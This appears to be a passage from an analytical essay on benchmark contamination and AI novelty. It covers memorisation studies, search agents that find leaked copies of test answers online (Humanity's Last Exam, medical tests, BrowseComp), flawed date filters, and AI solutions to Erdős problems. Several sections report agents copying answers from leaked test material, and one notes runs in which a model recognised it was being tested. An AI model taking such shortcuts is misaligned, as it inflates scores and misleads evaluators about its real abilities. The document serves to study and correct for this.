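To find out what was happening inside a model, the researchers used *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. The most direct way to measure this would be to train the model again without the document and see how much less likely the answer became. Doing that for thousands of documents would cost far too much, so influence functions estimate the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in training:

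influence of a document = sum over all the model's weights of (how far the document would shift that weight × how much a shift in that weight would change the log-probability of the answer)

A large positive score means that training on the document made the answer more likely.

The researchers needed a model with public training data, so they used OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, and chose 40 papers they knew it had trained on. They wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question for each paper. Then they ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer.

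For the blanks, the source paper came first in 31 of 40 cases (77.5%) and was always in the top three. For the generated questions, it came first in 7 of 40 cases (17.5%) and was in the top three in 25%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was clearly recalling the papers when it filled in the blanks, and that recall was much harder when it answered the generated questions.

The difference is large, but part of it may come from shared wording. A fill-in-the-blank question reproduces most of the abstract, so the paper would probably rank highly even if the model couldn't recall the missing term. The scores also measure the paper's influence on an answer, not whether the model could have answered correctly without it.

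The source paper ranked first for 7 of the 40 generated questions, whereas a random ranking would put it first about once in 10,000 tries. Turning a theorem into a new question weakened the connection to the paper but did not remove it.

### Blocked recall or changed difficulty

Zhang and colleagues think the drop disappeared because rewriting changes a problem enough that the model no longer recalls its source. The light rewriting of LiveCodeBench supports this, since swapping one kind of bracket for another should hardly affect how hard a problem is. If they are right, rewriting should lower scores on the older problems and leave scores on the newer ones about the same.

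The generated questions are harder to interpret, because the difficulty of the papers may have changed over the 26 months. The change that an evaluator sees combines two effects:

observed change after the cutoff = gain from easier questions − loss of help from memory

A rise of 2.2 points could mean that memory gave the model no help and the later questions were slightly easier. It could equally mean that memory added 3 points on the earlier questions and the later ones were easier by 5.2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial results.

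Comparing models with different cutoffs would help separate the effect of memory from a general change in difficulty, which a before-and-after average for a single model can't do. A paper from mid-2024 came out before Gemini 2.5 Flash's cutoff but after o3-mini's. If memory matters, Gemini's lead over o3-mini should be larger on those papers than on papers that are new to both models, while a change in difficulty should largely cancel out.

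In the first version of *Beyond Memorization*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) took the flat results on the same 1,643 questions as evidence that multi-step generated questions resist contamination, and urged others to build benchmarks this way. In the 2026 version, they explicitly do not claim that an absence of decay means an absence of contamination. The later reading is better because scores would stay flat if the questions had made memory useless, but also if memory still helped and the newer questions were easy enough to hide its loss.

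### What a date shows when search is off

*Test of Time* casts doubt on detecting memorisation by looking for a drop in a model's average score at its training cutoff. But a model can't have memorised a problem and answer that first appeared after its training, whether or not its score drops. An evaluator who tests a downloadable model on problems from after its release therefore doesn't need to look for a drop.

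An evaluator who looks for one and finds none learns little, especially if someone has rewritten the problems or nobody has checked their difficulty.

Even a recent problem may have older versions that the model has met. Once the problems are public, evaluators can search for older versions and report the score with and without the matched questions, as in the arithmetic for the 14-billion-weight model. A high score on the unmatched questions is much harder to attribute to memory.

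For the September domino puzzle, the evaluator would have to search under more than one name. Graph theorists call a domino covering of a board a perfect matching, and physicists call it a dimer covering. A search for "dominoes" could easily miss a 1990s physics paper that gives the number of coverings for exactly that board.

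## How often do models with search find the answer itself?

If the evaluator has looked for older versions of the September puzzle under all its names and found none, the agent is unlikely to have memorised the answer. With search on, however, it could still open the forum thread. How serious this risk is depends on how often agents find and use such pages. Since 2025, several groups have measured this by going through the logs of agents taking well-known tests.

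### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, who named search-time contamination, ran three of Perplexity's search agents (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on three tests not designed for search. They recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test. The contamination rate was about 3.4% for all three agents on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA (a set of 4,326 short factual questions), and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA.

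These counts are rough. The check misses copies on blogs or in papers, so the true rates may be higher. But it also counts pages without confirming that they showed the answer to the question the agent was working on. For Humanity's Last Exam, the program only searches for the letters "hle", so it would also count a Hugging Face dataset about athletes.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers asked them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence than the first comparison because the questions were the same both times.

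The effect on the whole score is easy to work out:

points added by leaks = share of questions with a leak × fall in accuracy on those questions when the leak is blocked

For Humanity's Last Exam, if the 15% means percentage points, this gives 3.4% × 15, or about half a point. Han and colleagues make a fair point that small amounts matter on this exam, since OpenAI's o3 beat o4-mini by only 2.2%, but half a point would not have reversed that result.

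The rates are also specific to Perplexity's agents. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models with their own search tools almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that several of those tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews, a limitation that developers could easily remove.

Test-makers have tried to prevent this kind of copying. People must fill in a form to access the official versions of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, and both contain marker strings like those in BIG-Bench. Neither measure stops someone with access from uploading a public copy, and the researchers found uploaded copies with the marker removed.

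### Searching only pages older than the test

Han and colleagues then compared five search settings:

- the whole web
- no search
- everything except Hugging Face
- Hugging Face alone
- only pages dated no later than the day before the test's release

Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with full web access as without search, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains. On GPQA, scores barely changed with the level of web access, presumably because most of the questions the agents could answer with the web they could also answer without it.

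The last setting is the most interesting because a page older than a test can't be a copy of it. Scores in that setting stayed well above those without search, so much of what search contributed seems to have been ordinary research. But they were consistently lower than with the whole web on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. Han and colleagues suggest that pages published after the test's release, such as copies and commentary, account for the difference.

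This would be strong evidence if the date filter worked. Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, so the filter should have removed only a few months of pages. Experts had already answered the exam's questions, so few of those pages would have helped a model legitimately. But Perplexity's filter depends on the dates in each page's metadata. Perplexity says that pages without this metadata may escape the filter, and that results can be incomplete for material from before or after the cutoff date. An undated copy of the exam that escaped the filter could have raised the score, and the loss of useful older pages could have lowered it, but the experiment can't show which error was larger.

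### How much a date filter lets through

Google and DuckDuckGo also let users limit a search by date, but their filters often let later information through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested them on almost 400 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For each question, they set the filter to before the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages. A third of the pages contained later information. At least one page directly revealed the outcome for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. These figures are approximate because a language model graded the pages, and its grades exactly matched human ones for 76% of a sample of 134.

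An agent would not read all 100 pages. In 2025, 93 questions had at least one revealing page, and these had 2.6 on average. An agent that opened ten of the 100 pages at random would miss every revealing page about three-quarters of the time. But real agents open the pages that look most relevant, so they would probably find a revealing page more often.

Some of the leaks came from updated pages and sidebars, which Paleka and colleagues had already noticed. Others are harder to guard against. One page about NATO was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined in 2023, so checking the page's own date would not have caught the leak. Another page, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran, ran to 2025 and included no war, which answers the question of whether there would be a war by 2024.

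The order of search results can also leak information, as with the "wuhan" search. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" and limited the results to pages from before 2022, articles about conflict in the Middle East appeared prominently, probably because of the Hamas attack on that date in 2023.

To see how much leaks help, El Lahib and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b forecast the 93 questions. They scored it by the average squared gap between its probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. It scored 0.24 both without search and with clean pages, but 0.11 with pages that revealed a lot. The 0.11 score somewhat exaggerates the danger, because the model received only the revealing pages, about five per question, and did not have to pick them out from the rest.

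Date filters leaked less when the cutoff was recent. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. Websites have had less time to change their pages since a recent cutoff. A filter should therefore work somewhat better for the domino puzzle, since an October search limited to pages from before September has only about a month of changes to exclude.

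### Three grades of leak in medical tests

An agent can find a copy of a test without finding the answer to the question in front of it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* therefore distinguishes three grades:

- In a *metadata leak*, the search results include an address that points to the test or to a site that hosts exam questions.
- In a *context leak*, the agent opens a page with the question's wording or its source, but without the answer.
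- In an *answer leak*, it opens a page with both the question and the answer.

The researchers mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, because they could read its full logs. They gave it six sets of questions, mostly from medicine.

Metadata leaks were very common, but the definition is loose. The program that detected them looked for general words such as "quiz" and "test" in a web address, so a page about a blood test would apparently count. Answer leaks were defined much more strictly, since a language model had to find both a long word-for-word stretch of the question and the correct answer on the page. When people checked the model's decisions on 160 questions from one of the sets, it had caught 83% of the answer leaks and raised no false alarms.

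The paper's counts give the following shares of questions with an answer leak:

| Test | Released | Questions | Answer leaked | Correct when leaked | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97% | 91% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 98% | 95% |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 95% | 87% |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 74% | 41% |
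| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 2025 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 25% |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 89% | 76% |

Some of the leaking pages were revision websites, and the test-makers may have taken the questions from them. Like the domino thread, such pages don't derive from the test, so the table includes cases that aren't search-time contamination in the strict sense.

### Do older tests leak more?

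The researchers think that earlier tests leak more because they have been online for longer. The table shows that the agent found leaked answers for 15% of the questions in the three older tests and 1.2% in the three newer ones. Most of this gap comes from MedMCQA, which accounts for 507 of the 583 leaks in the older group. Without it, the older rate drops to 4.2%. MedQA, the oldest test, leaked slightly less often than Medbullets.

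A test's questions can also be older than its release date suggests. The Medbullets questions appeared on Twitter between April 2022 and December 2023, so many of them have been public for nearly as long as MedMCQA. Medbullets questions still leaked only about an eighth as often as MedMCQA questions.

A question's age probably matters less than how widely people have copied it. MedMCQA's questions come from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India, and exam-preparation sites republish them. The agent also had more chances to find a copy on MedMCQA, where it averaged 16 turns per question, than on MedQA, where it averaged fewer than 7. Even a very new test can leak if researchers print its questions in a paper, as happened with MedXpertQA.

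None of these studies measured the rate for a puzzle posted last week. It could be lower than on established tests, because a new puzzle has few copies. But in the domino case, one page contains both the exact wording and the solution, so an agent that pasted the puzzle into a search engine might well find the solution at once.

### How much leaked answers add to a score

The paper puts the inflation at up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without a metadata leak (20.8%). That figure overestimates what leaked answers contributed, because the agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions. Getting all three wrong would have lowered its score by only 2 points.

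The agent answered 16 of the 77 questions without a metadata leak and 21 of the 72 with one. With samples this small, the difference may well be due to chance.

Comparing questions with and without a leak also assumes that they are equally hard. Questions with a leak are probably harder, because an agent searches for longer on hard questions and so is more likely to reach a page that mentions the test. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 86% on questions with a metadata leak and 90% on those without, which would mean that the leaks lowered its score if the questions were equally hard.

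Leaks were so common in MedMCQA that we can still roughly estimate how much they raised the agent's score. The agent answered 481 of the 507 leaked questions correctly. Without search, it scored 72.5% on the whole test. If it would have scored the same on the leaked questions, it would have answered 367 of them correctly, and the leaks added about 5.4 points to its overall score. If it would have scored 84%, as it did with search on questions that had only a metadata leak, they added about 2.5 points. The true figure could be higher if the leaked questions were unusually hard.

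Comparing the agent's provisional answers before and after a leak avoids some of this trouble because the question stays the same. On MedMCQA, 19% of its answers were correct at the turn when it found the leaked answer, and 79% at the next turn. The 19% is artificially low because the researchers counted a turn as wrong when the agent had not yet given an answer. Still, accuracy changed far less after the other two kinds of leak, rising from 14% to 26% after a context leak and falling from 28% to 17% after a metadata leak.

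The researchers also fitted a model from medical statistics, where it usually describes how long patients survive:

chance of first reaching the right answer at this turn = baseline for this turn × exp(*a* × metadata + *b* × context + *c* × answer)

Each of the three variables is 0 until its kind of leak happens and 1 afterwards. An answer leak multiplied the chance by between 2.2 and 8.9, depending on the test. The 8.9 is very uncertain because it comes from Humanity's Last Exam, which had three leaked questions. A metadata leak was associated with a lower chance on five of the six tests, as one would expect if these leaks mostly occur on hard questions.

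A high leak rate may inflate a score only slightly. In a smaller trial on 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. The leaks can't have added much, because the model could already answer nearly every question.

The rate varied by agent in the same trial. Step Deep Research reached leaked answers for 9 of the 100 questions, and Valyu, which draws on selected professional sources, reached none. But on a test whose questions come from PubMed, a database of medical papers that Valyu can search, the researchers found leaks for most of the 100 questions they tried (the paper gives both 65% and 78%). A single lookup rate for "models with search" would therefore mean very little. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, raising the rate from 3% to 25% was enough to turn good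 evidence into weak evidence.

### BrowseComp with the leaks blocked

BrowseComp tests web research, so an agent is supposed to find the answers online, whereas doing so on a reasoning test would avoid the task. On BrowseComp, finding an answer online is illegitimate only if the agent gets it from material derived from the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that such material can make little difference to a score. In February, Anthropic reported that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved 86.81% of BrowseComp's 1,266 problems. An improved detection program later flagged 11 of the solutions as unintended. In some of these runs, the model had recognised that it was taking a test. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 problems. The agents still solved eight, which brought the corrected score to 86.57%.

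Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by almost four times as much, but copying an answer doesn't show that the agent would have failed without it. Anthropic made a similar correction for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still solved 5 of 11 flagged problems. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Both corrections understate the original effect of copying on the scores, because Anthropic had already screened the runs once and the new program was meant to catch what the old one had missed.

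A more recent comparison covers open agents that lead on tests like BrowseComp. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, flagged a run if the agent had gone to a site associated with the test and a language model confirmed that the page closely matched the question. They then blocked those routes, including Hugging Face datasets, GitHub repositories and local files, and measured accuracy again:

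| Agent | Runs with a leak | Correct on leaked questions, before and after blocking | Correct overall, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

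For Agents-A1, the formula from the Scale AI study gives 11.2% × 45.1, or 5.1 points, which equals the fall in its overall score. The formula also closely fits the other rows. The leak rate alone poorly predicts how far a score falls, since Apodex-mini leaked more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but its score fell less.

Blocking the leaks left the five agents in the same order but changed their order relative to a sixth, Glasseeker-9B, which Pang and colleagues built themselves and tested only with the leaks blocked. It scored 61.6%, below the original score of Agents-A1 and above the corrected one. Pang and colleagues had an obvious interest in that result, but the case for comparing agents under the same restrictions is good.

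### Searching for an answer or confirming a guess

Blocking copies of the test doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. When Pang and colleagues took away all tools, GPT-5.5 could still answer up to 28% of BrowseComp's questions, while a group of much smaller open models averaged 1.5%.

*LiveBrowseComp* examines how far agents search only to confirm what they remember. The researchers first had agents search a fixed collection of documents with everything that supported the right answers removed. The average for six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, although an agent that already remembered an answer should have done about as well in both cases. (These figures count a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct.) MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

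The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm what they remember, and struggle when they can't. This is plausible, but the instructions may explain part of the drop. Models without search were told to give their best guess, while the standard instructions for searching said to avoid unsupported speculation. A searching model that remembered the right answer but found no support for it therefore had some reason not to give it. The collection also still contained documents that looked relevant but didn't lead to the answer.

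The logs are consistent with this. For each model examined, more than half of the search queries started from something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a page it had retrieved. When a search did return evidence for the right answer, the model used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The second result is more worrying, because good human researchers also start from hunches but shouldn't ignore the evidence they find.

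### Questions that nobody could have memorised

The researchers wrote questions that depend on events from the previous 90 days, so that a model's memory would not help. They took the events from six databases covering news, films, video games, sport, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. They discarded famous events, because developers might add these to a model soon after they happen, and facts that were likely to change, such as a film's total earnings.

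Trained writers then turned each event into a multi-step question with one short answer. Other people checked that the answer was correct and, as far as they could tell, the only one. They dropped a question if any of three people could solve it within half an hour, or if older web pages could replace all its recent evidence. This left 335 questions.

The answers need not be recent. One question asks for the year of a security flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. To identify the tool, the solver needs the severity score of a different flaw, which became public in 2026. A model could have learned about the older flaw in training and still be unable to answer, because it would not know which flaw the question was about.

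Without search, all 11 models the researchers tested scored below 2%. With search, they averaged between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4) over four attempts. On BrowseComp, the same models had scored between 51.4% and 77.3%.

To test whether the scores were lower because the new questions are harder, the researchers gave both sets to people who had written none of them and who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for someone who has to look everything up.

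The loss of memory may not explain the whole fall. If it did, scores should have fallen furthest for the models that had remembered the most answers. MiniMax M2.5 could answer more than twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory as Kimi K2.5, but their scores fell by similar amounts, 32 points for MiniMax and 30 for Kimi. Obscure recent pages may also be harder for an agent to find, which could have lowered every model's score because they all used the same search service.

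The researchers also report that a model's rank on BrowseComp no longer reliably predicts its rank on the new test. This claim seems too strong, because the same three models took the top three places on both tests, and most of the change in ranking is due to DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without that model, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

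Recency is useful in this test because it stops agents from answering from memory, and the scores below 2% are direct evidence that it did. An evaluator can't tell from the date how much of a success came from finding the right pages and how much from reasoning about them, but may not need to for a test of web research.

### How long the questions stay recent

Newer LiveBrowseComp results, available by October, show how much a score depends on the software around the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 38.3% in the original test and 48.1% when Pang and colleagues ran it with their own software. The original researchers had deliberately not let the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of space, as many commercial agents do. Whatever the cause, the ten-point gap is about twice the largest effect of leaks in the BrowseComp table.

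The questions are going out of date. They rely on events from the three months before the researchers built the test, which they published in May 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has a training cutoff of June 2026, so those events no longer fall after its cutoff, although it may not have learned such obscure facts. The researchers have also put the test on Hugging Face, where Perplexity's agents found copies of Humanity's Last Exam. Evaluators testing the newest models should block that site and repeat the run without search to see whether the scores are still below 2%.

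## Is it novel if the answer is unpublished but the methods are known?

An agent can't copy an unpublished answer, but it may still find everything it needs to work the answer out. If nobody had posted a solution to the September domino puzzle, the agent could still have read how to turn a board into a matrix and then calculated the determinant. The number would be new, but a sceptic could fairly call the work an exercise. Mathematicians now have the same argument about AI's work on research problems.

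### A hundred questions from Leipzig

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* aimed for this middle ground. The 49 mathematicians who wrote its questions based each one on publicly accessible research but asked about something a paper would normally leave out, such as an example too long to include. Each answer had to be definite and hard to guess. The rules excluded open problems and anything that relied on unpublished proofs, although many contributors would have preferred to ask about their current work.

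One question is how many ways the numbers 1 to 20 can be arranged so that exactly 30 pairs are out of order and two patterns, 1324 and 2314, never occur. (An arrangement contains 1324 if four of its numbers, read from left to right, are in the same relative order as 1, 3, 2, 4.) Much has been published on counting such arrangements, but a solver would probably have to calculate this number.

The best score in a single run rose from 44 in May to 91 in September. The May models had neither web search nor code, and the September models had both. It is tempting to credit search, but the models had changed too:

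| Model | Web search | Code | Questions solved per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Off | Off | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, extended thinking | Available | Available | 79 (average of three runs) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On | Off | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, higher effort | On | On | 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | On | On | 91 |

The score rose 24 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol with search, another 22 when code was switched on and the effort setting was raised, and one more with GPT-6 Astra. So only about half of the 47-point rise came at a step where search changed, and the model also changed at that step. Search may even have hurt performance there, since GPT-5.6 Sol with search but no code gave no answer to 16 questions.

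Search could account for more than the 24 points, because it may help more when a model can calculate with what it finds. To isolate its effect, the evaluators would have needed to run a new model with code but without search. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 79, which suggests that tools and longer thinking could explain much of the rise without a new generation of models. However, the evaluators gave GPT-5.5 Pro extra attempts when it produced no answer.

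How the mathematicians chose the questions also held down the May scores. They could submit a question only if at most three of the five models then in use had solved it, and many revised their questions after seeing the models' replies. GPT-5.5 averaged 52 per run when an outside company later ran it 20 times on each question. The September scores may be too high because the questions, though not the answers, had been public since June, before the developers released those models, and some of the contributors' related papers had come out.

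Search can't have been essential for most of the questions, because at least one of the five models solved 59 of them in May without it.

### Searching the literature and understanding it

In an online discussion of the benchmark, a reader contrasted searching the literature with solving a problem from scratch. Someone who had contributed questions replied that a literature search would not solve them, but that a person who *understands* the literature on a question can derive the answer without new research. The contributor thought that a PhD in the exact field would need days to weeks to understand and solve one of these problems, and stressed that this was still far from research mathematics.

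The commenter andy99 was unimpressed by this kind of success and wanted to see a novel technique. They would expect a well-trained model to solve any integral that can be solved with integration by parts, a standard calculus method.

andy99 is right that using a known technique doesn't show that a model can invent one. But a student who knows integration by parts still has to recognise when it applies, and this gets much harder when there are hundreds of techniques and a solution needs several of them. The May scores suggest that models differ a lot in this skill. All five had presumably trained on much of the same mathematical literature, yet GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions and Grok 4.3 solved 6.

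A commenter in that discussion also argued, less convincingly, that the five-model filter excluded answers trivially contained in the training data, because all the models should have known them. A question could pass the filter even if three of the models had memorised its answer. Models also vary greatly in what they memorise, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did on HumanEval.

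The Leipzig scores are therefore good evidence of generalisation, since the models solved problems that differed from those they had seen. They are almost no evidence of whether a model can produce a new method. The Erdős problems are more useful for testing that, because people who knew the standard methods well had failed to solve some of them.

### From old papers to problem 728

In autumn 2025, ChatGPT's best-known successes on the Erdős problems were solutions it found in old papers. That December, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2. They noticed the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier.

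Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human had. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that another user pointed out within a few hours that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto then asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

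The pair's next attempt held up better. Problem 728 is about factorials, where *n*! means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It asks how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* when

*a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!

Erdős and three co-authors published the problem in 1975, but their wording allowed uninteresting solutions in which *a* and *b* are enormous. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives a day-by-day account. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro. Aristotle, a tool from the company Harmonic, had translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. People on the website decided that the proof answered only one reading of the problem, and agreed on which reading Erdős must have intended. On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version too, and by the next day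 Aristotle had a complete formal proof.

Going by these dates, the corrected problem had been open for about a day. Tao dates the reconstruction less exactly, to "the last few months". Either way, mathematicians had had very little time to try the corrected version of a 50-year-old problem.

### How much of the proof was already known

The proof looks for solutions of a special form: *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*. The condition then becomes that one binomial coefficient divides another:

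C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*)

Here C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. One number divides another if, for every prime *p*, it contains no more factors of *p* than the other does. By an old result called Kummer's theorem, the number of factors of *p* in C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of carries when adding *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and adding 11 to 11 needs two carries, so C(6, 3) = 20 contains exactly two factors of 2.

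The rest of the proof is a counting argument. In any range of large numbers, most choices of *m* produce many carries in every relevant base. It is also rare for one of the next *k* numbers to be divisible by an unusually high power of some prime. The choices that fail either condition are too few to fill the range, so some *m* must satisfy both.

Sothanaphan traces similar strategies to Erdős in 1968 and to a 2015 paper by Carl Pomerance, which showed that, for any fixed *k*, the number *m* + *k* divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost all *m*. The AI proof lets *k* grow with *m* and handles a more complicated divisor. This is a real extension, but apparently not a difficult one for someone with the right expertise. When people on the website asked Pomerance about it, he replied on 11 January that modifying his argument should give a similar result, and he then wrote it up. AI systems also solved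 problems 729 and 401 on 10 and 11 January, and small changes to the proof for 728 turned out to be enough to settle both.

A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had apparently solved, searched for an earlier solution to problem 728 and found none. The AI's solution was new, but it gives an evaluator no evidence of a new method.

### Tao's categories and warnings

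By January there were enough examples for Tao to sort AI's contributions to the Erdős problems into four kinds:

1. AI alone produces a short solution that largely follows a standard technique. In many of these cases, someone also finds a very similar result in the literature.
2. AI improves or modifies an existing solution, for instance by completing a partial one. The original may come from a person or another AI.
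3. People and AI work together closely, with AI supplying crucial calculations or steps, and reach a moderately complicated and novel solution.
4. People write a difficult research paper mostly by traditional means and use AI for tasks such as code, references and pictures.

He described this as a trade-off in which the solution tended to be easier or less novel the more the AI did. Problem 728 fits the first category well, and Pomerance's note soon made it fit even better.

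Part of the trade-off comes from which problems people give to AI. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, autonomous systems can work through long lists cheaply, so people use them on obscure problems, many of which have simple solutions. Tao estimated that 1% to 2% of the open Erdős problems were easy enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal help. In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353, or about 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

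Tao also warned against reading too much into these successes. The difficulty of the problems varies by several orders of magnitude, and many of the easier ones have never had serious attention. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because generations of mathematicians failed to solve it, or because nobody closely read the paper it appeared in. Literature reviews also miss earlier solutions, as the one for problem 333 did. Because people rarely report failures, a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the tools succeed.

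These warnings apply to age as a measure of novelty. The statement of problem 728 was 50 years old, its correct version was new, and the age of its methods was somewhere in between. To judge how hard people had tried, an evaluator would need to know who attempted the problem and what they tried, and a date on a website doesn't include that information.

### Problem 1196 and the wrong turn

The evidence that people tried to solve problem 1196 is much better. It concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*. In 1966, he and two co-authors conjectured that if all the members are very large, the score can't be much more than 1. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture of Erdős in his doctoral thesis, had lowered the proven upper limit to about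 1.399 and then got stuck.

In April 2026, Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing the problem's history, and the model solved it from one prompt. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* quotes Tao's explanation that everyone who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

The key formula expresses log *n* as a sum over the divisors of *n*. Each divisor that is a power of a prime *p* contributes log *p*, and the others contribute nothing. For 12, the divisors 2 and 4 each contribute log 2, the divisor 3 contributes log 3, and the total is log 12. Mathematicians had long known this formula, but GPT-5.4 Pro's proof led to an unusual use of it. Dividing the contributions by log *n* turns them into probabilities. Starting from 12, one divides by 2 with probability 28%, by 4 with probability 28%, or by 3 with probability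 44%, then does the same with the result until reaching 1.

Each number in such a random chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can't contain two numbers from the same chain. The probabilities that a chain passes through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable starting points, these probabilities nearly match the terms 1/(*a* log *a*), which gives the limit of 1 that Erdős wanted.

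Much of the earlier work can also be described using a chain, but one that always removes the largest prime factor. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, say that the random version seems to have been overlooked since Erdős's 1935 paper. They used it to prove another 1966 conjecture, to prove a corrected version of a conjecture that specialists had seen as unifying the area, and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's thesis result. GPT models also helped with several of these proofs.

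The formula was old, and Lichtman found the model's original write-up so poor that it took an expert to work out what it meant. But the way of applying the formula was new to the area, and it solved problems that specialists had cared about. This is much closer to what andy99 asked for than problem 728 was. It also didn't fit Tao's trade-off from three months earlier, because the AI produced the first proof by itself.

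### A counterexample from known parts

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and this time nobody could argue that mathematicians had neglected the problem. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed in 1946 that a suitably scaled square grid does slightly better than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that nothing does substantially better:

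- For the grid, the number of pairs grows like *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, and this exponent gets closer and closer to 1.
- For the model's arrangements, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. In one simplified version of the proof, that amount is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is absurdly small but enough to disprove the conjecture.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains where the ideas came from. The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system fixed and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of ever more complicated number systems.

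Most parts of the proof were already in the literature. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build such sequences of number systems, later papers had built ones with stronger properties than the proof needed, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting trick for another purpose. The new steps were applying these methods to points in the plane and letting the number systems grow without limit.

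Experts had good reasons to miss the counterexample. Will Sawin points out that the obvious generalisation, replacing the grid's number system with any other fixed one, gives exactly the same bound as Erdős's grid, so someone who tried it would see no sign that the choice of number system mattered. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using growing number systems, but he found them frightening to work with. According to Bloom, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with number systems, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish.

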